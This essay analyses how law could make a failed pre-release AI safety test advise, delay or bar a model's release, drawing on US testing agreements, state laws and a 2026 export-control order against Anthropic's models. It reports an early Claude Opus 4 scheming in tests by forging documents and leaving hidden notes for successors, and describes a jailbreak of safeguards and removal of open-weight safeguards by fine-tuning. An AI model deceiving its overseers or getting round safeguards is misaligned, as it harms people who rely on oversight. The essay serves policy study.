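# What a failed safety test should do to an AI model's release: advise, delay or bar

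## What is an adverse finding, and what can the law make it do?

An adverse finding is an evaluator's conclusion that an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a dangerous capability, or that the safeguards around it are inadequate. The evaluator is a government body or private organisation that tests the model before its developer releases it. The finding by itself only provides information, and the law determines what the developer must do about it. The developer may be free to ignore it, may have to hold the model back until the danger is smaller, or may lose the right to release the model at all. A delay can be more severe than a ban, because a suspension that ends only when the developer has proved the model safe could easily outlast a ban that the government must defend in court within a month.

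### What evaluators test, and who they are

An evaluator tests what a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, gives help with cyberattacks as an example and adds that companies and governments base some highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests.

Tests for biological risk show what the work involves. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, described its tests in the September 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Much of the testing used an earlier version without safeguards, because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through attack scenarios with it and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and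 a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. In a separate exercise, five PhD biologists, paired with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Automated tests covered virology questions and the design of DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis companies' screening.

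The company had to reduce all this to a yes or a no. A model meets its lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model meets this threshold, and treated Mythos 5.1 as though it did. Even a careful evaluator's conclusion is a judgement rather than a direct measurement, though how far to trust such tests is a separate question.

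Anthropic ran most of these tests in-house and brought in outside testers for some. Governments also test models. The US evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Documents from the first half of 2026 call it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), and the evaluator's NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding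 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers frequently gave it models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

### From "it can" to "it should not be released"

Testing a model with its safeguards removed is a good way to learn what it can do, but a poor way to learn what will happen after its release. Morphine is equally strong in a hospital and on the street, but the two places differ in who can get it and who is watching. Similarly, "the model can do X" describes only the model's capability. "Releasing it is unacceptably risky" adds judgements about whether the safeguards will hold, who will use the model, and whether its benefits are worth the remaining danger.

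The same capability can therefore support opposite decisions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations that want Mythos for research in those fields must apply for access. For version 5.1, the company assumed the model had the dangerous capability and still judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". It relied on filters that screen use in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, and security against theft of the model, among other protections.

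OpenAI asked the two questions separately in August 2025, when it published its gpt-oss models for anyone to download. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), staff first fine-tuned the larger model for harm (trained it further on chosen examples) and concluded that it stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber danger. They then asked whether the release would significantly advance what openly available models could already do in biology. They thought this unlikely because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most evaluations. This second question concerns what NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called marginal risk in a 2024 report, meaning the risk that a release adds to that posed by existing technology. A model could fail the first test badly and still add little risk. *Who Does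 Withholding Delay?* (2026), an analysis of open releases, goes further, arguing that two equally capable models can warrant different release policies if they differ in the substitutes available to an attacker, the reach of defences or the speed of deployment.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, makes the judgement about risk a separate step. Developers who sign up commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk, determining whether the model meets them, and then deciding whether to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer chooses its own risk tolerance but must fix it in advance, so that it cannot relax the standard when a launch is near. A US legislator might prefer an official to make the judgement, and might specify what to weigh, as the U.S. House of Representatives'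 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, does by comparing a model's anticipated benefits with its catastrophic risk.

The distinction matters for the law because skill at answering the first question gives an evaluator no special authority on the second. A virologist can say whether a set of instructions would work, but their expertise doesn't extend to whether a country should accept a small chance of an epidemic in exchange for a free and very useful model. If a statute makes the evaluator's report trigger a ban automatically, the evaluator in effect answers both questions, even if it was asked only the first.

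### Three designs and four choices

Under an **advisory design**, the developer may release the model despite the adverse finding. The finding may still embarrass the developer, alarm its customers or later help a plaintiff.

Under a **delaying design**, the finding suspends release until the developer meets stated conditions or a time limit expires. The usual condition is a mitigation, a change to the model or its release that reduces the danger found. Developers sometimes delay releases voluntarily, but a delaying law makes the delay mandatory. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a voluntary delay in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls.

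Under a **prohibitive design**, an adverse finding leads to an indefinite ban on release. The ban may later be lifted, but the developer has no end date and no set of conditions that, once met, would entitle it to release the model.

These designs differ in four ways. One is the default, meaning what happens to the release if the government does nothing. An advisory rule lets the release go ahead, a prohibitive rule blocks it, and a delaying rule can do either. If the suspension lapses on a fixed date, an understaffed agency that misses the date allows the release. If the suspension lasts until an official confirms that the developer has met the conditions, an understaffed agency can hold up the release, perhaps for a year, without ever deciding to.

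A legislature also has to say who decides after the evaluator reports. It could leave the decision to the developer or give it to the evaluator, an official or a court. Separating the tester from the decider protects the test from politics in principle, but the separation can weaken in practice. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the Trump administration was planning in October 2026 to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

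The law also determines who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and loses if it falls short. The government may have to show that the release is too dangerous, or the developer may have to show that it is safe enough. These two rules can produce opposite results from the same evidence. The choice between them matters most when the evidence is thin, as it often will be for a new kind of model.

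The last choice is how the restriction ends. It might end on a set date, on proof of a mitigation, or when an official makes a new decision, or the law might not specify an end. A 90-day delay that an official can renew indefinitely by signing a form is hard to tell from a ban. A drafter can guard against that by requiring a new finding for each renewal, as the FRONTIER Act would, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

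### The legal terms, with everyday examples

Suppose you lend a neighbour $2,000 and the neighbour says it was a gift. If you sue, you carry the **burden of proof**, which means you have to produce evidence that it was a loan, and you lose if the judge cannot tell who is right.

The **standard of proof** is how convincing the evidence must be. On the same facts, one jury may acquit a driver who hit a cyclist and another may order the driver to pay the cyclist's medical bills, and both verdicts can be correct. The prosecutor must prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, while the cyclist, in a civil suit, need only show that the driver's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury.

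The other terms concern challenges to the government. Take a landowner who has spread gravel over a boggy plot in order to build a house. A federal official writes to warn that the plot may be a protected wetland. The landowner usually cannot take that letter to court, because the agency has not finished making up its mind and the letter changes nobody's legal position. An order to remove the gravel, with fines for every day of refusal, is different. It is a **final agency action**, a completed official decision with legal consequences, and US courts usually require one before they will review what an agency has done. (A developer with an advisory finding against it may be in the position of the landowner with the letter: worse off in practice, but with nothing to appeal.)

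Once the case is in court, the **standard of review** determines how closely the judge re-examines the agency's decision. Under a deferential standard, the judge upholds the order if the agency had reasonable grounds for calling the plot a wetland, even if the judge would have decided otherwise. Under the most searching standard, the judge decides the question afresh. The standard of review is different from the standard of proof, which determines how sure the first decision-maker must be.

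Lawsuits are slow, and the landowner does not want to dig up the gravel and then win the case months later. So the landowner asks for a **stay**, a court order that suspends the decision while the court hears the challenge.

### Published weights, and the case of Model M

A model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can keep them on its own servers and let customers send in requests, or it can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". A company that runs a model as a service can block a user, repair a filter or shut the service down, but it can do none of this to a file on somebody else's computer. People who download the weights can copy, modify, host and share them without the developer being able to see or influence what they do, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling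 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier expert report, according to which no one can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of all the existing copies. Safeguards trained into the model are part of the downloaded file, but users can remove them. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have used fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples to reverse techniques meant to make open models resist tampering. A test that is reported after release doesn't help much either. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, dated its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on an earlier Z.ai model, 8 July 2026, which was 22 days after the weights had gone online.

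Model M is a hypothetical open-weight model whose developer plans to publish the weights in 30 days. The evaluator reports that, with its safeguards removed, Model M would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The developer disputes the test method.

Model M combines a bad test result with a plan to put the weights online, and each of these has occurred in a real case. Anthropic wrote that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards, but it was not planning to put that model's weights online. OpenAI did put the weights of gpt-oss online, after testing what the model could do when trained for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this training improved the model's performance, especially in biology, but left it on average below o3, a closed OpenAI model. The researchers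 concluded that the release might add some new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

Having its safeguards removed is a laboratory condition for a model on a company's servers, but a competent stranger could do this to Model M soon after downloading it. The gap between capability and risk is therefore smaller than it was for Claude, but it remains. The evaluator has not said whether other open models already offer the same help, how many people could use it, or how much Model M would benefit everyone else.

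Under an advisory design, the developer may still publish on day 30, and any dispute about the test method takes place in public. Under a delaying design, publication is postponed, and the developer may find it quicker to change the model than to win the argument about the test, although a mitigation that still works after publication is much harder to build than a filter on a server. Under a prohibitive design, the developer cannot avoid the dispute by changing the model and has to challenge the finding or the decision based on it.

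If the evaluator's method and the developer's criticism of it are both reasonable, and nobody can settle the matter in 30 days, the developer can release the weights if the government bears the burden of proof, but not if the developer bears it. A court can't easily gain time by staying the order. When a court stays an order to remove gravel, the landowner can leave it in place, and the agency can still have it removed after winning. But if a judge stays an order against Model M, the developer can publish the weights the next morning, and a ruling for the government six months later won't recover any of the copies. Refusing the stay delays the developer by those six months, which may be most of the model's commercial life, but it lets the court rule before the weights are published.

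## What happens today when testing shows that a model is dangerous?

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a developer to hold back a model that an evaluator has found dangerous. The government tests models by agreement with the companies that make them, and state laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to publish what they know about the risks. This system is advisory, but the Commerce Department also has powers that Congress wrote to control exports, and in June 2026 it used them against two Anthropic models three days after their release. A US developer with a bad test result may therefore still face government intervention.

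### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's evaluator, known as CAISI until it was renamed in the autumn, tests unreleased models that developers provide voluntarily. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would provide theirs, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. President Biden had ordered AI companies to run safety tests and share the results before release, but President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. If a model does badly in a CAISI test now, the agency can tell the developer what it found and alert other officials, but it has no power to delay or block the model's release.

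Officials can still object informally. Platformer reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, a model unusually skilled at exploiting software flaws, from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials cited security and a concern that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the larger group and government customers. Anthropic denied that it lacked the computing power. When officials object informally, no one has to record which reason was decisive.

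The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave pre-release testing more structure, though only for cyber capabilities. The order, which Trump signed on June 2, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. The NSA director then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer that joins the voluntary scheme can request this decision while still developing the model. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

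The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. A model above the threshold becomes a covered model, and its developer may then offer it for review, but the developer has no duty to repair, delay or drop it. The order limits the government's early access to 30 days, and officials cannot extend that period to delay a release if they dislike what they find.

Section 3(c) goes further and rules out reading the testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Developers could still need a licence, because section 3(c) limits only what those provisions authorise, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Ten days after the order, Commerce used one of the powers that section 5(a) preserves.

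The voluntary framework may contain terms that the order does not. For example, developers could have agreed to pause after certain results. Outsiders still could not check this on September 9, when a coalition letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process.

Three weeks after that letter, on September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its main steps are for each company to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The controls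 include monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

Suppose those controls work and reveal that a new model can write malware for power stations. The auditor can report that the controls work, the directors can read the report, and the company can still release the model, because neither account of the accord mentions a duty to withhold it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Duball found no enforcement mechanism among the announcements. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but doing so would make audits compulsory and still leave the release decision to the company.

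### State laws: disclosing a danger and withholding a model

A duty to disclose requires a developer to tell the public or an official about a risk, while a duty to withhold requires it not to release the model. The two can look alike in a statute because both usually begin with a risk assessment, but a developer with a duty only to disclose can comply by publishing an alarming report and releasing the model on the same day.

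California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their mitigations are adequate. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played, but the law does not make deployment depend on a good result. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

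SB 53 can create a duty to withhold a model only by requiring large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a company has written that it will not deploy a model above a certain danger level without specified safeguards, deploying one without them could break the law. But the company chooses what to promise, and can later rewrite the promise as long as it publishes the change and a justification. The publication requirement makes it harder to abandon a commitment quietly in the week of a launch, but it gives the public no say in how strict the commitment is in the first place.

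New York's RAISE Act originally included a ban on certain dangerous releases, but amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature removed it. The final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach of requiring published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 likewise leaves the release decision to the developer, whatever it requires them to publish, audit or report, unless its operative text makes deployment conditional on a test result.

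### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Like the later versions, they shared one underlying model, and the less restricted Mythos went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company told reporters that the government had also approved the release.

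Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. What happened next is disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise described a failed attempt to get a pause. Anthropic's statements of June 12 and June 30 mention no such request.

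At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered people abroad, foreigners in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Commerce threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

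On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The letter contained no technical details, and Anthropic wrote on June 12 that officials had given it only verbal evidence. So most of what the public knows about the Amazon finding comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back.

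Anthropic first said that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it saw had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then, Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

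Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He and Anthropic may have been describing the same demonstration, since working exploit code for one minor flaw is loosely a cyber weapon, but they disagreed sharply about its severity. Anthropic's account is easier to check because the company named other models that it said could do the same thing. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own evaluator was less alarmed than the department it belongs to, but this is also Anthropic's account.

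Some observers doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason for the June order. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Others thought that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word." The evidence doesn't settle the motive. Amazon's report gave officials a real security reason to act, but it doesn't explain why they reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with comparable abilities.

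### What Anthropic did to get the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless requests during ordinary coding work. The company also promised to:

- give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them;
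- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic presented these as an extension of existing work. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, describes a more explicit bargain in which Commerce dropped the licence requirement and Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use.

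The remedy addressed the jailbreak much more directly than the concern behind Commerce's order, which had restricted access by foreigners. Lutnick attributed the order's withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Yet foreigners regained access to Fable along with everybody else, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals. Officials probably wanted the safeguard repaired and used export law because it was the quickest tool they had.

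The order was formally a prohibition with no end date, although Anthropic could have applied for a licence. In practice it was an 18-day delay. CAISI tested the safeguards, but Lutnick decided whether the models could come back. They would have stayed off if he had done nothing, so Anthropic had to satisfy him without a written standard to meet.

### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company needs a licence for a specified kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment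 to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions cited in Anthropic's letter. 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

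A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. A customer types a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives evidently agreed, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

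The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best replies open to Commerce. One relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a foreign laboratory copy some of the model's abilities, Commerce could argue that giving access amounts to releasing the technology. But engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the compiled program that a computer runs, and the regulations still don't treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Another reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build controlled items. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably works for answers that would help with cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled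 items that their answers would help anyone build.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with access to the letter's text, called the framework novel and uncertain. Members of Congress also had doubts, and a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) described the order as a significant new application of export controls. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review before the order and that none was required.

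### What a court can still review

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The act lets a judge examine the agency's record, suspend the decision during the case, and set it aside if it was arbitrary or ignored important evidence.

Congress removed that route for export controls. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821(a), reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), functions exercised under the export-control statute "shall not be subject to" the Administrative Procedure Act's main procedural rules or to sections 701 through 706, its provisions on judicial review. The exceptions mainly concern penalty proceedings. A company could in principle defy an order and contest the fine, but it would risk criminal prosecution.

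Anthropic's strongest factual point was that much weaker models could do what Fable had done. A judge could ordinarily ask whether the agency had considered this and why it regulated only one company's model. Section 4821 bars those questions, which makes the developer's most helpful evidence the hardest to use in court.

One of the two remaining kinds of challenge is to argue that the official acted ultra vires, meaning outside the powers that Congress granted. The federal appeals court in Washington allowed such a claim in *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), but FedEx lost. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the same court refused interim relief to a Chinese textile company and stressed that this review is narrow. The plaintiff must show that the agency plainly crossed a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just that the plaintiff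 has the better reading of an ambiguous word. Even if most specialists accepted the argument that access is not an export, it might fail this test, because Commerce could reply that Congress never clearly excluded access.

The plaintiff can also argue that the order violated the Constitution, for instance by punishing a company for its speech. Anthropic won a constitutional case in August 2026, though it concerned the Pentagon's blacklisting and not the export controls. Judge Rita Lin described the government's record as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the blacklisting had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and rejected the idea that invoking national security gives officials "a blank check to punish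 and retaliate". The ruling suggests that judges will scrutinize a national security claim when there is evidence of retaliation. It would help a developer much less if officials had only misjudged a test.

Anthropic complied with the June order and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated, alleging among other things that Commerce had exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left no restriction for a judge to lift. An official who expects to lose can end most such cases the same way, leaving the legal question open for the next order.

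### From a released model to an unreleased one

Commerce acted after Fable's release, on a private company's report, and the pre-release tests had apparently gone well. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the government would respond to a bad test result before release. It does show that a good result doesn't protect a developer from later government action. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, objected in a commentary that the government had reviewed and cleared the model before launch and then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. Nothing in the voluntary arrangements prevented this, because no law made the earlier clearance binding on Commerce.

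OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a closer match. In late June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI showed the government what its new models could do before launching them. At the government's request, it then released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected broader availability within weeks. The government issued no order, and neither Axios nor Mayer Brown mentions an adverse finding. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight, which very likely influenced its response. Because officials could switch off its product too, its compliance was only partly voluntary.

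Commerce could presumably send the same kind of letter before a release, since neither provision it cited depends on whether a model is already on sale. Its legal position might be stronger for published weights than for Fable. Rozenshtein considers the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and posting them online sends them abroad. Timing would matter a great deal, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated.

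Under current federal law, the developer of Model M may publish on day 30 despite the evaluator's report. A licence requirement imposed on day 29 could stop it. That requirement would have no fixed end date, Commerce would not have to disclose its evidence, and there would be very little prospect of review. An order on day 31 would come too late to recover the copies. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would try to make its own procedure the only one, but for now an official who is worried about Model M has good reason to act early and on thin evidence.

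## What does an advisory finding achieve if the developer may ignore it?

An advisory finding leaves the release decision with the developer, so it works only if it persuades the developer or if ignoring it has consequences the developer wants to avoid. Evaluators have persuaded AI companies to change models and tests, but mostly when the company already agreed or the change was easy to make. The evidence that ignoring advice has such consequences comes mainly from other fields.

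### The advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to examine an early version of the model. Apollo's tests give a model a goal and a chance to pursue it by underhand means, such as copying itself to another server. The early version deceived more than any other model Apollo had studied. In some runs it forged legal documents and left hidden notes for its successors. Apollo thought this version wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

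Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. While investigating, staff found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. They restored it, made several other changes to the training, and released a later version. Anthropic also published Apollo's advice in the system card.

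Nobody had rerun Apollo's tests on the final version by then. Anthropic acknowledged this, but wrote that it believed from similar scenarios that the model now behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". Apollo later tested the released model, and the results, reported in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, partly supported that belief. The rate of scheming had roughly halved when the prompt merely stated a goal, though it was still higher than for any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, and it had not changed significantly when the prompt said that nothing else mattered.

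Anthropic went on to change the snapshot that the advice concerned, so it would be unfair to say that it ignored the advice. The missing step was a retest of the version that customers would get, which no law required. A legislature could require that retest without giving the evaluator any power over the release.

Apollo later doubted its own wording. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or which safeguards the finished product would have, and it remained unsure whether its advice was overly cautious. Apollo now thinks it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment. That would have given the developer something to do, whereas advice that merely opposes release is easy to dismiss. Outside evaluators commonly lack knowledge of the product because they often get limited access, limited information and little time,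 according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). A developer that wants to release anyway can truthfully reply that the evaluator hadn't seen everything.

### Who counts the recommendations?

Before publishing the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to assess a test in which it had fine-tuned the larger model to be harmful: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent, and declined the other 11.

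OpenAI published its reasons for declining the other three urgent proposals. One reviewer wanted every test to let the model make many attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little benefit from doing it in every test. Another wanted to drop ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, from the danger thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal. The third proposal was a comparison with closed models that refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions used in the tests. The main benefit of publishing these reasons is that specialists can dispute them. OpenAI does not explain in the model card why it declined the eight less urgent proposals.

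The evaluator and the developer can also disagree about what counts as adoption. METR (2025) wrote 17 of the recommendations and understood OpenAI to have adopted nine, though METR's own table adds up to eight. One of METR's urgent requests was for clear criteria for calling a model's capability "High". OpenAI listed this as done, but METR considered it only partly addressed because OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" without disclosing them. A law that asks developers to report which advice they followed should probably let the evaluator publish its own count.

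OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The reviewers improved the evidence for the release decision but did not advise on the decision itself.

### Publication

The public learned of Apollo's advice because Anthropic chose to publish it. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the recommendation the next day. Customers and journalists can't press a developer about a finding they haven't seen, so most of the other pressures depend on publication.

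Developers often control whether a finding is published. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing, and make anything they discover by using an unreleased model confidential. That includes findings from unreleased snapshots of a model whose final version is already on sale. Under such terms, a finding like Apollo's could stay secret even after launch. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the result.

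METR (2026) worked under similar terms when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful model OpenAI launched in June 2026. OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Even a published finding may be hard to use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a safeguard test that SecureBio ran after the model's limited launch, in which Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts. The best models refuse over 90%. That looks like a weakness, but SecureBio's summary makes no recommendation about release, and a non-biologist can't easily tell whether the gap should have delayed it. This makes the finding much harder to report than Apollo's blunt but less careful sentence.

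### What can make ignoring advice expensive

A comply-or-explain rule lets an organisation reject a recommendation if it publishes its reasons. Companies listed in London follow the UK's corporate governance code on this basis. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot regulate anyone. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt it, and must give reasons for refusing. California's SB 53 does not require AI developers to respond to outside evaluators' findings.

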